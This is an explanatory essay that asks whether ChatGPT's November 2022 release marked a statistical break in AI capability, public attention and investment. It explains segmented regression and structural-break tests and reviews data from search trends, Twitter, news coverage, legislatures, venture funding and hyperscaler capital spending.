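# Did ChatGPT mark a break? Measuring acceleration in AI and the public response to AI events

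## What would count as a break, and what happened in November 2022?

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a computer program that answers typed questions and requests in ordinary prose. The American company OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and many people treat that date as the start of a new period in artificial intelligence (AI). Two claims usually accompany this view. One is that AI began to advance much faster once ChatGPT appeared, and the other is that single events since then, such as a new model or an accident, have swung public opinion of AI. Ordinary statistics can test both claims once it is clear which quantity is supposed to have changed and how.

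Jason Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, started a daily survey of American adults in April 2024. In *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2026) gave two reasons for it. AI development had appeared to be in "a moment of extreme acceleration" since ChatGPT's release. He also expected incidents to push opinion up or down at times nobody could predict, and a daily survey would already have data from before each one. These are sensible reasons to run a survey, but the acceleration was an impression, and Jones gave no measure of how fast AI was developing. The figures he cited nearby, on media coverage and Google searches, concern how much people read and ask about AI, and he used them to argue that Americans were still forming their views.

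The release was modest. OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a research preview, made it free to use and asked people to report its mistakes. It ran on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. OpenAI had fine-tuned it (trained it further, on a narrower set of examples) from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies by quality. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scored replies, and adjusted the chatbot until it earned higher scores. The company had used the same methods for an earlier model, InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. VentureBeat's report on the day of the release, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*,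 treated the chatbot as an early demo and as part of the GPT-3.5 series, alongside a text model named davinci-003.

The public had already seen such systems earlier in 2022, when DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which make pictures from written descriptions, came out. GPT-4, a considerably stronger language model, followed ChatGPT in March 2023. The newsletter Technically attributed AI's arrival in public conversation less to the models than to who could use them, because developers had begun adding interfaces that anyone could use to what had been tools for programmers. If that is right, access to AI changed more in November 2022 than the technology did.

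The phrase "the ChatGPT moment" combines at least three data series that need separate charts. Attention is how much people search for, read, write or talk about AI. Investment is the money that goes into AI companies, chips and data centres. Capability is what the best models can do. Attitude, meaning what people think of AI, is separate from attention, since someone may read about AI every day and dislike it. The same model can have different dates in different series. The data behind *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, give GPT-3.5 a date of 15 March 2022, eight and a half months before the public could use its descendant, ChatGPT.

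Even if ChatGPT changed all three series, the changes would probably not share a date. Attention can jump within days, but investors need months to agree on a deal, and developers then have to spend the money on chips and researchers before they can release a better model. A break in capability in 2024 might therefore be a delayed effect of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, or it might be unrelated.

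### Jumps, bends and curves

A break is a date after which a series follows a different trend. The invented series below show the two main kinds of break and two forms of growth that people often mistake for one.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, no break | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Level shift | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 28 | 30 |
| Slope change | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 21 | 26 |
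| Steady exponential growth | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Superexponential growth | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 60 |

In a level shift, the series jumps once and then keeps its old rate of change. Here it gains an extra 10 in year 4 and then continues to rise by 2 a year. In a slope change, the rate rises or falls without a jump, in this case from 2 a year to 5. Only an upward slope change is an acceleration. The level shift puts the series higher at first (28 against 21 in year 4), but the series with the steeper slope gains 3 a year on it and is ahead by year 7. Mistaking a jump for an acceleration therefore leads to forecasts that are too high.

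Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period, so its doubling time stays constant. In superexponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. The last row of the table takes three years to go from 10 to 20, a year and a half to reach 40, and nine months to reach 80. It follows the formula 60/(6 − t), where t is the year, so it would become infinite in year 6. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Other superexponential series, such as 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, grow by a larger factor at every step but never become infinite.

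The last row matters for arguments about AI because its growth speeds up without a break. One rule generates every number in it, although most people who saw it on a chart would point to year 4 and ask what had happened. Speeding up is also different from growing fast, since this row grows more slowly than the steady exponential above it throughout the years in the table.

Steady exponential growth appears to have a break in it when drawn on an ordinary chart, where equal distances stand for equal amounts. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, reaching 1,024 after ten years, and the chart is ten centimetres high. In year 5 the curve is about three millimetres above the axis, and the final year alone takes up half the height. The curve looks flat for a long stretch and then seems to take off at around year 7. If the same series is extended to year 15 and redrawn at the same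 height, year 10 is three millimetres above the axis and the take-off moves to year 12, even though the growth rate hasn't changed. The apparent break is always a few doublings before the end of the data, and therefore close to the present.

On a logarithmic scale, every doubling adds the same height, so steady exponential growth becomes a straight line. A level shift on this scale is a one-off multiplication, a slope change is a change in the growth rate, and superexponential growth still bends upwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), for instance, used the logarithm of one capability measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete, to make its trend roughly straight before looking for a bend. A claim that a series broke is incomplete without a scale, because two straight segments will fit raw exponential data much better than one even when the growth rate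 has never changed.

### How segmented regression measures a break

The standard tool is segmented regression, which fits separate straight lines before and after a date. Researchers in public health use it a great deal to judge new laws and policies. In the form that Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, set out, the equation is, apart from an error term for random scatter:

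y = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − T)·D

Here y is the quantity of interest, t is time and T is the date of the event. D equals 0 before the event and 1 from the event onwards, so the last two terms are zero before then. The starting level is a, and b is the slope before the event. The level shift, c, is the jump at T. The slope change, d, multiplies the time since the event, so the new slope is b + d.

Suppose a = 10, b = 2, c = 6 and d = 3, with the event in month 5. The series runs 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 in months 0 to 4 and then continues as follows.

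| Month | Observed value | Old trend continued | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 | 20 | 6 |
| 6 | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| 7 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| 8 | 41 | 26 | 15 |

The difference starts at 6 (the level shift) and grows by 3 a month (the slope change). Simply comparing averages would overstate the break. The mean rises by 19.5, from 14 before the event to 33.5 after it, but the old trend would have produced 9 of those points. Before-and-after comparisons of AI investment or AI news coverage often have this problem, because both were already rising before the event.

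An analyst can drop c and look only for a bend, or drop d and look only for a jump. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, advised making that choice before seeing the results, from what one knows about how the event would work and how long it would take. Trying several shapes and keeping the one that fits best makes it more likely that random variation will pass for an effect. (They write the last term with t in place of t − T. The fitted lines are the same, but c then measures the gap between the two lines at time zero instead of at the event, so one cannot compare values of c across papers without checking the formula.)

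Neighbouring points in a time series also tend to resemble each other, which is called autocorrelation. Ordinary regression treats each point as independent evidence, so it makes the margins of error too small when neighbours are alike. Turner and colleagues reanalysed 190 published series with six methods, most of which allow for autocorrelation. Pairs of methods gave different results on statistical significance in 4 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on the pair. Charts of the AI frontier, meaning the best score that any released model has reached by a given date, are especially prone to this problem because a record can never fall, so each point depends on the one before it.

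### Known dates and searched dates

The strength of evidence needed to show a break depends on how the date was chosen. An analyst who names the date before looking at the series needs only one comparison, which economists call a Chow test. It fits one line to all the data, then separate lines before and after the date, and checks whether the separate lines reduce the errors by more than chance would allow. An analyst who does not know the date can run the same test at every possible date and keep the best result, but the ordinary threshold is then far too lenient, because noise alone can produce a convincing bend somewhere. With twenty independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, though still well above 5 per cent.

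In his lecture notes *Structural Breaks*, the econometrician Bruce Hansen (2012) searched quarterly American economic data from 1960 to 2011 for a date at which any of seven coefficients changed. The largest test statistic was 27, just above the 1 per cent significance threshold of 26.7 for a searched date. The threshold would have been about 18.5 if the date had been fixed beforehand. When Hansen recalculated the threshold by simulation, which suits small samples better, the probability of so large a value without any break was about 11 per cent, so the result was no longer significant. He also warned that these tests have little power near the end of a series, and recommended excluding candidate dates in the first and last 15 per cent. This is a problem for AI, where the boldest claims usually concern the last few months.

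The Davies test corrects for searching across many possible dates. According to R Documentation's *Testing for a change in the slope*, the manual page for a widely used implementation, the software spaces candidate dates (ten by default) evenly along the series and tests for a slope change at each as though the date were known. It then takes the strongest result and corrects its p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no bend. The corrected p-value is an upper limit, so the test is slightly biased towards finding no bend. The test detects bends, not jumps, and dating a bend requires a separate fit. Jones used both the test and a fit on his survey and found that support for AI development had turned downwards in April 2025.

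A different remedy is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more numbers to adjust. The BIC therefore combines the size of the errors with a penalty for each adjustable number, equal to the natural logarithm of the number of data points. A lower score is better. Epoch AI used the BIC on 17 frontier models, after trying 5,000 candidate dates for a bend. The straight line scored 50.4 and the bent line 47.0. The bent line's closer fit lowered its score by about 9 points, but its two extra numbers, the second slope and the date of the bend, each added about 2.8.

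That is moderate evidence for a bend, and weaker evidence for any particular date. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, but when the analysts resampled the data, the middle 90 per cent of the estimates ran from March 2023 to August 2024. The BIC also ranks only the models included in the comparison, and Epoch AI acknowledged that this one did not include a smoothly accelerating curve.

For capability, 30 November 2022 can be treated as a known date and given the easier test, because nobody picked it by looking at benchmark scores. The easier test is harder to justify for attention. The date is famous because so many people noticed ChatGPT, so it was picked partly on the basis of the attention data. A jump in attention on that day therefore has to be large enough to pass the stricter test as well.

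### The trend without ChatGPT

Every figure in the third column of the worked example, which continues the old trend, is a guess at what would have happened without the event. Statisticians call this the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so segmented regression estimates it by extending the earlier line, and the estimated effect is only as accurate as that extension.

The superexponential series shows how badly this method can fail. A straight line fitted to its first three values, 10, 12 and 15, reaches about 22 in year 5, but the actual value is 60. Anyone using this method would attribute the difference of 38 to a well-known product released in year 3, even though the series followed one rule throughout. Taking logarithms first would reduce the error but not remove it, because the series also bends upwards on a logarithmic scale. A longer record from before the event helps more, provided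 the earlier years belong to the same trend.

Other events in the same months are harder to deal with. Lopez Bernal and colleagues illustrated their method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which took effect in January 2005. Hospital admissions for acute coronary events, such as heart attacks, fell by 11 per cent relative to the earlier trend. But a new blood test for heart damage had been spreading through Italian hospitals since 2000, and a change in diagnosis could alter the count regardless of the ban. Many more such events surround November 2022. OpenAI released davinci-003 in the same week as ChatGPT. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model both appeared on 14 March. Central banks were raising interest rates throughout, which affects all kinds of investment. In annual data, all of the 2023 events fall into the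 first year "after ChatGPT", and no regression can separate them.

A control series can help isolate the event's effect. It is a second series that the other influences would have affected but the event should not have. For investment, a natural candidate is funding for start-ups outside AI, which was subject to the same interest rates. But if investors moved money from other start-ups into AI, the control would fall as AI funding rose, and the gap between them would exaggerate the effect. For capability, it is difficult to think of any control, because every developer of language models saw ChatGPT succeed at the same time.

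Testing for a break also requires data from before and after the date, and for attitudes such data often don't exist. Jones ran a weekly survey on support for AI from 2020 but posted its final update in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. His daily survey began more than sixteen months after the release and worded the question differently, so neither survey can show whether opinion changed in November 2022.

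## Did public attention to AI break when ChatGPT appeared?

Attention was more likely than investment or capability to change as soon as ChatGPT came out. It rose steeply over the following months, but the rise may have begun earlier, since image generators had been in the news for much of 2022. It may also have been a spike, after which attention returned to its old level, rather than a lasting level shift. The two look the same for the first few months, and the most detailed studies of the launch have no data after May 2023. Cruder data series that run into 2025 and 2026 are more useful for telling them apart.

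### Google searches

Google Trends is Google's public tool for comparing how often people search for things. It doesn't give counts, but sets the highest point on a chart to 100 and expresses every other point as a percentage of it. A term that climbs from 2 to 100 has become fifty times as popular, but the 100 could represent a thousand searches or a hundred million. The scale also changes with each new peak. If searches later reach double the old peak, the old 100 becomes 50 and the old 2 becomes 1. Growth before 2022 is therefore hard to see on a chart that includes ChatGPT's later popularity, because the earlier values become so small.

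Search data can also mislead when a term has several meanings. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) charts searches for technical terms since 2013 using G-TAB, a program that puts separate Google Trends queries on one scale. The results for "attention", the name of a mechanism inside language models, were badly distorted by searches for the everyday word. More specific phrases gave clearer results, and searches for "large language models" had been rising since late 2021, a year before ChatGPT.

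*How popular is ChatGPT?* (Stewart, 2023) compares American searches for ChatGPT and OpenAI with searches for more familiar topics. Stewart wrote it for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, twelve weeks after ChatGPT's release. In that time, Americans had searched for ChatGPT more than for Taylor Swift, but only about a third as often as for the word game Wordle, which had lost two-thirds of its searches since the previous spring. For most of OpenAI's existence, Americans had searched for the company less than for Blockbuster Video, a rental chain that closed in 2014. Searches for OpenAI then rose about fifteenfold, to roughly the level of Samsung.

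Searches about AI in general grew much less. Worldwide, they had roughly matched searches about dinosaurs for most of a decade, then tripled to the level of searches about birds. Stewart measured the tripling from the announcement of DALL-E 2's trial version, less than a year earlier, so it includes any interest that picture generators attracted. Searches about AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, had quadrupled in two years without an obvious jump at either release. Stewart judged these trends by eye, without statistical tests, and left open whether the interest would last.

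The second part of AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* examined users instead of searches, and found that the phone game Pokémon GO had grown substantially faster than ChatGPT, contrary to the claim that no app had ever grown so fast. That claim seems to have started with an analyst at the bank UBS who could not recall an app growing at that pace, and news outlets reported the remark as a record. ChatGPT was still an outlier, and it had no advance publicity, unlike Pokémon GO, which had months of it.

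Interest in ChatGPT showed signs of fading within seven months of its release. The web analytics firm Similarweb estimated that visits to ChatGPT's website fell by 9.7 per cent in June 2023, and Fortune (2023) suggested that people might be getting a little tired of chatbots. The dip did not last. Ahrefs, which sells search data, reported in *ChatGPT Gets Googled More Than YouTube, Instagram, Facebook, and TikTok* (2026) that worldwide searches for ChatGPT had overtaken those for YouTube in April 2025. *Top Google searches July 2026* (2026), from the search marketing trade site SEO-Day, gives 94.6 million American searches a month for "chatgpt" and 45.9 million for "wordle". ChatGPT therefore had about twice as many searches as Wordle, up from a third as many in the earlier comparison. The two comparisons use different data, and interest in Wordle also changes over time, but no plausible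 correction would show that interest in ChatGPT spiked and then faded.

However, these later figures are weaker evidence of attention than they look. Many people type a website's name into Google to open it, which is why "gmail" and "youtube" are near the top of the same list. A search for ChatGPT was probably a sign of curiosity in early 2023, but by 2026 a good part of the searches must come from people opening it to use it.

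### Posts on Twitter

Social media data avoids that problem because people don't tweet about AI in order to open a chatbot. Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023), in *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, took a 10 per cent random sample of tweets from May 2020 to April 2023. They counted how many different users each week wrote an English tweet tagged #AI or #ArtificialIntelligence. Counting users limits the influence of prolific accounts, and the researchers also removed likely bots. The number of users held steady until about December 2022 and then climbed rapidly. Google searches for AI followed the same pattern in the United States and worldwide.

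The flat stretch is informative because it covers the spring and summer of 2022, when Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion all came out. In a separate collection ending on 26 March 2023, Miyazaki and colleagues found about 350,000 tweets about Midjourney over roughly a year and 230,000 about Stable Diffusion over seven months, compared with 1.75 million about ChatGPT in less than four months. GPT-4 drew 245,000 in its first thirteen days, slightly more than GPT-3 had drawn in nearly three years.

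Some of the additional tweets had little to do with AI. Before ChatGPT's release, the words most typical of AI tweets included "data", "datascience" and "bigdata". Afterwards, they included "openai" and "gpt", but also "memecoins" and "binance", a cryptocurrency exchange. Miyazaki and colleagues compared this to hashtag hijacking, in which people attach a popular tag to unrelated posts to get them noticed. The rise in users is real, but it therefore overstates how many more people were discussing AI.

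The same researchers also followed 3,000 people who had mentioned a generative AI tool. They aligned each person's tweets by the day of the first mention and fitted a segmented regression. The number of people tweeting about AI jumped at that point and fell slightly over the next 60 days. The method itself produces part of the jump, because someone who names an AI tool for the first time has usually just become interested in AI. The slow decline afterwards is more informative because it suggests that most of the new interest lasted at least two months.

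### News coverage

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published by 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites in the six months on either side of ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 to 842, a factor of 6.4. (The abstract reports a tenfold rise, which does not match these averages.) Growth varied widely between sites. BuzzFeed's coverage roughly tripled, while only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles dated from before the release. At most sites, between half and three-quarters of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT, so a substantial minority discussed AI without mentioning it.

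The factor of 6.4 may be somewhat too high. The team found the articles through Google in mid-2023, and Google may favour recent pages. The factor also compares averages, so it includes any growth that was already happening. Still, these two problems seem unlikely to explain most of a sixfold rise.

The rise also took months. Karanouh (2023), in *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges*, counted headlines about AI or ChatGPT in 100 popular outlets from 23 November 2022. There were 173 in the last eight days of November (22 a day), 748 in December (24 a day) and 2,716 in February (97 a day). Most of the growth in Karanouh's series came in the new year, although eight days is a short baseline and Ryazanov and colleagues saw their own counts start to climb around the end of November. Karanouh attributed part of the growth to further products, including Microsoft's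 February relaunch of its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology. ChatGPT probably prompted some of those launches.

News coverage of AI changed in content as well as volume. Ryazanov and colleagues used a program to label parts of 49,120 sentences mentioning AI by the kind of situation they describe, such as a warning, a statement or a work of art. After ChatGPT's release, journalists quoted people more often, wrote more about leaders and wrote proportionally less about images. The share of labels for warnings tripled. Two people then read 400 sentences with danger-related labels, half from before the release and half from after. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the other in 31 and 67.5 per cent. Much of the change involved specific abuses such as fraud, but sentences about vague or unspecified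 threats from AI also roughly doubled.

Danger-related articles on these sites became more common after the release mainly because the sites published more articles, and less because their tone changed. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose only from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Multiplying those shares by the monthly averages gives about 50 such articles a month before the release and 377 after it. If the share had not changed, there would still have been 317 a month after the release.

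Other researchers have longer series. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, a survey of Swiss attitudes, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) also searched a database of 187 Swiss news outlets for "artificial intelligence" in German, French and Italian. AI's share of all news tripled from 2000 to 2025. A share is a better measure than a count because it doesn't rise just because outlets publish more. The search would miss articles that named ChatGPT without using the full phrase, so the true increase may be larger.

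*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that articles related to AI risks rose from 0.31 per cent of all Wall Street Journal articles in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025, with a particularly sharp increase after 2022. These two percentages alone do not establish a break, since steady exponential growth, with a doubling about every two years, would also connect them. The Swiss and American series do show that coverage remained high more than two years after ChatGPT's launch.

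### Parliaments and company reports

Attention in parliaments also rose sharply and has mostly stayed up. Baumann and colleagues found a major rise in AI-related interventions in the Swiss parliament between 2015 and 2024. In the United States, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, counts 18 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The 2025 figure was about a fifth lower than in 2023 but still more than five times the 2022 figure. Members of Congress proposed 171 AI bills in 2023 and 221 in 2024, nearly three times as many as in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). Only four AI bills passed in 2024, so the number of proposals reflects legislators' attention to AI more than their action on it.

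Mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries show a less dramatic change. They rose 21 per cent, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, and had grown more than ninefold since 2016, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*. This implies average growth of at least 33 per cent a year between 2016 and 2023. Mentions may well have jumped in 2023 itself, but they had been rising for years, and growth in 2024 was slower than the earlier average.

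Companies reacted later. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) tracks mentions of AI in companies' annual reports. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk was 4.8 per cent in 2022, 9.8 per cent in 2023, 30.4 per cent in 2024 and 41.2 per cent in 2025. Most reports published in 2023 covered financial years ending in 2022, and 2024 was the first full reporting cycle after ChatGPT. Taken alone, this series would therefore place the break in 2024, more than a year after the event that probably caused it. Mentions of companies adopting AI began rising earlier, from 13.8 per cent of reports in 2020 to 22.5 per cent in 2022, and reached 45.2 per cent in 2025.

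### Was the rise already under way?

News coverage of AI had already peaked and declined before ChatGPT appeared, though it was still high by historical standards. Ryazanov and colleagues, reviewing previous research, noted that coverage began to increase strongly around 2014 to 2016. In one study they cited, Brantner and Saurwein found that about 40 per cent of all mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 were from 2018. In another, Nguyen and Hekman found that coverage in leading English-language outlets had declined since 2018. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2018 would predict far more coverage in 2023 than extending the trend from 2018 onwards, so the estimated effect of ChatGPT's release would be smaller.

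*Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) tests for a break at ChatGPT's launch, using a joint model of AI innovation and the public response to it. For each month of 2022, the researchers compared the twelve months before with the twelve months after, and measured how much better the model fitted when they allowed it to differ between the two periods. Four of the months contained a milestone, namely the releases of DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT, and the White House's AI Bill of Rights. The other eight were placebos, where a sound test should find nothing unusual. The fit improved most for February, a placebo, while the month of ChatGPT's release ranked eleventh out of twelve. Yet the estimated links between innovation and response changed more around ChatGPT's launch than at any other date tested.

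This is weak evidence against a break in attention. The test looks for a change in how innovation and public response affect each other, and the amount of attention could jump without that changing. The placebos were also contaminated, because each window ran for a year after its month and even the earliest ones included ChatGPT's first weeks. A split in February 2022 could therefore score well because of what happened that December. The researchers treated the analysis as exploratory.

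The flat Twitter series is better evidence on timing because it has more than two years of weekly data from before ChatGPT's release. Interest among specialists and companies and discussion of AI in legislatures were already growing before November 2022. There is little sign of a comparable rise among the wider public until ChatGPT appeared.

### Does attention to AI fade?

The classic argument for expecting public attention to fade comes from the American economist Anthony Downs, who proposed in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public concern about a problem goes through an issue-attention cycle. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, describe its five stages. At first, the problem exists but the public has not noticed it. Alarm and enthusiasm follow, then people realise what a solution would cost, and interest gradually declines. In the last stage,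 the issue enters what Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest" (quoted in Cahn).

Downs thought that problems which had been through the cycle would almost always get more attention on average than those the public had yet to discover. Peters and Hogwood tested this on 2,071 changes to the organisation of the American federal government between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation, replacement or closure of an agency. In the five policy areas where they could compare both sides of a peak, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. They argued that a surge of interest creates programmes and agencies that remain after the public moves on. An issue can also peak twice. In natural resources, 26 per cent of all activity over the period took place in the 1930s, 8 per cent in the 1950s and 29 per cent in the 1970s.

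Public attention to a single AI release can rise and fall within weeks. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Specialists noticed at once, but the wider reaction peaked a week later, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). By 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store, and the chipmaker Nvidia had lost about $590 billion in market value in a day. On the social network Bluesky, posts naming DeepSeek surged and then died away before 1 March. DeepSeek led ChatGPT on Google Trends for a single day, 28 January, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek became the world's most popular AI term for 24 hours*.

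DeepSeek also came sixth in Google's worldwide list of trending searches for 2025, which Search Engine Journal published. Google's own assistant, Gemini, came first. The list picks out searches with "a major spike in interest" (Rogers, 2025, *Year in Search 2025*), so a high place on it is evidence that interest peaked, but not that it stayed high. The search figures for July 2026 are monthly totals, which would hide a surge as short as DeepSeek's, so they cannot show whether that year's model releases produced similar peaks.

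News coverage also comes in spikes. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish media, summarises earlier research which found that English-language coverage of generative AI rises around technical breakthroughs and policy debates. These short peaks can occur alongside a lasting rise in the coverage between them, and someone who looks only at the days after a release will mistake the peak for the usual level.

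The decline in public attention that Downs predicted has so far been slight for AI as a whole. Congressional hearings come closest to his pattern. They peaked in 2023 and then fell partway, but stayed far above their earlier level. The wave of news coverage that peaked in 2018 may have been an earlier cycle, much like the first peak in attention to natural resources. But mentions of AI risk in company reports were still rising in 2025, and searches for ChatGPT, measured relative to searches for Wordle, were far higher in 2026 than early on. Downs was also writing about social problems, which people can stop thinking about once a solution looks expensive. AI is a product that many people use every day, and its developers keep releasing new versions.

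The shape of the break differs between series. The number of witnesses at hearings jumped within a year and then stopped growing, which looks like a level shift. Searches for ChatGPT kept climbing for years, but came to partly reflect people using it. The Twitter series ended too early to distinguish a jump from faster growth. Overall, the evidence supports a large and lasting rise in public attention that began around the release, but it does not establish that attention has been accelerating since.

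## Did investment in AI break at the same time?

Investors responded to ChatGPT at different speeds depending on what they were buying. Some share prices moved within two weeks, sales of AI chips jumped within about six months, and total private funding of AI companies fell for another year before growing again. Each series also has its own history before November 2022, including a venture capital boom in 2021 and the fastest rise in American interest rates for four decades.

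### Private funding of AI companies

The broadest series comes from Stanford HAI, which adds up private investment, such as venture capital and private equity, in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013.

| Year | Private AI investment ($ billion) | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 43.1 | |
| 2019 | 58.2 | +35% |
| 2020 | 73.8 | +27% |
| 2021 | 145.4 | +97% |
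| 2022 | 113.0 | −22% |
| 2023 | 104.3 | −8% |
| 2024 | 151.5 | +45% |
| 2025 | 344.7 | +128% |

AI investment therefore fell in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. It grew again in 2024 but did not surge until 2025, which began 25 months after the release.

Whether funding in 2025 was above the old trend depends on which years define that trend. Funding grew by about 31 per cent a year from 2018 to 2020. At that rate it would have reached roughly $283 billion in 2025, and the actual figure was 22 per cent higher. Including the 2021 peak raises the earlier growth rate to 50 per cent and the prediction for 2025 to about $735 billion, more than twice what investors spent. Extending the fall from 2021 to 2022 instead gives a prediction of only about $53 billion. The predictions differ this much because the data before ChatGPT contain a boom and the start of a slump, and no straight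 line fits both.

Higher interest rates explain much of the slump. When safe assets pay more, investors have less reason to put money into young companies, and start-ups of all kinds lost funding in 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT could still have had a large effect on AI funding despite the fall in 2023, because funding might have fallen much further without it.

The figures for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content, support that reading. According to Stanford HAI's report for the previous year, generative AI funding in 2024 was more than eight times its 2022 level, but it grew only 19 per cent in 2024. Most of the increase therefore came in 2023, within 13 months of ChatGPT's release, while total AI funding was falling. This looks like a level shift. In 2025 generative AI funding more than tripled again, to $170.9 billion, and that increase made up at least $114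 billion of the $193 billion rise in total AI funding.

Some investors had backed generative AI before ChatGPT's release. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, raised $101 million in October 2022. These sums are small compared with those of 2023, so earlier interest can explain why investors chose generative AI but hardly why they invested so much more. Labelling is harder to rule out as a cause. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2025), which uses the same underlying data, warns that keywords and industry tags determine which firms count as generative AI, and that some firms are misclassified. If a software company began calling itself an AI company in 2023, its funding would add to the series even if its business had not changed.

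Our World in Data also warns that one very large deal can cause a spike. OpenAI's $40 billion round made up 12 per cent of all private AI investment in 2025, but the total would still have doubled without it. Stanford HAI counted 28 deals above $1 billion, up from 15 in 2024, while deals under $50 million rose from 2,951 to 4,464. The number of deals of known size grew by 56 per cent and their average size by 46 per cent, so very large deals explain only part of the surge.

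### AI's share of venture capital

AI's share of venture funding is unaffected by anything that affects all start-ups equally, including interest rates. Grabow (2024), who leads work on American venture capital at the accounting firm EY, gave the firm's figures in *These boom-and-bust tech cycles*. AI companies received an average of 10 per cent of venture investment from 2013 to 2022, and 17 per cent in the first quarter of 2024.

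AI's share of start-up funding rose partly because total funding shrank. American start-ups raised $341 billion in 2021, or about $85 billion a quarter, but only $32.8 billion in the first quarter of 2024. If AI received its average share in 2021, its funding fell from about $8.5 billion a quarter that year to $5.6 billion in early 2024, a smaller proportional drop than for start-ups overall.

A ten-year average can't show when a break happened. The increase was visible 13 to 16 months after ChatGPT's release, but the share may have been climbing since well before 2022. EY's figures also don't show whether the share jumped once or kept growing. Semafor's *Two years ago, ChatGPT triggered an AI boom* (2024) reports that 35 per cent of venture-funded start-ups were AI-related for most of 2024, but those companies could have received a much smaller or larger share of the money.

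### Capital spending by the largest technology companies

Start-up funding excludes the larger sums that established companies invest in their own businesses. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on lasting assets such as buildings and machines. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft put most of their capex into data centres, although Amazon also builds warehouses.

The four companies' annual reports show combined cash purchases of property and equipment of about $93 billion in 2020, $125 billion in 2021, $150 billion in 2022, $140 billion in 2023 and $217 billion in 2024. (Microsoft's years end in June.) Counts that also include some leased equipment are higher. On that basis, Tom's Hardware (2026) put the 2025 total at about $410 billion. By late October 2026 the companies expected to spend $720–740 billion that year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald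 2026), a regular tally of their results. They had spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

Growth averaged 27 per cent a year from 2020 to 2022, and spending then dipped in 2023. The upturn came in 2024, at least 13 months after ChatGPT's release. Spending has grown much faster since then, which makes this the clearest slope change among the money series. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* used company filings to build a consistent measure for the same four companies and Oracle, and found growth of about 70 per cent a year since March 2023. Epoch AI chose GPT-4's release as the starting point, so the analysis doesn't test whether the trend changed then. Epoch AI's projection from the new trend was close. In February 2026 it projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and the companies spent $156.1 billion,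 according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Amazon's warehouses make the break harder to date. The company built many during the pandemic and then cut back, and its capex fell by about $11 billion in 2023, more than the fall for the four companies combined. That decline could have masked a boom in AI data centres. But capex at Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, shows the same delay. It drifted down as a share of revenue from 2015 to 2023 and then climbed steeply to more than 75 per cent, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*.

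The change appears later still in American national accounts. In *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, Klein (2026) calculates from official data that business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings in the third quarter of 2026 was more than double the level implied by its trend before ChatGPT. This spending was stable from 2009 to 2024, averaging 1.3 per cent of the economy, but had reached 2.5 per cent by that quarter, rising particularly fast since the end of 2024. The change may appear later partly because these figures cover all businesses, most of which were not building AI data centres in 2024.

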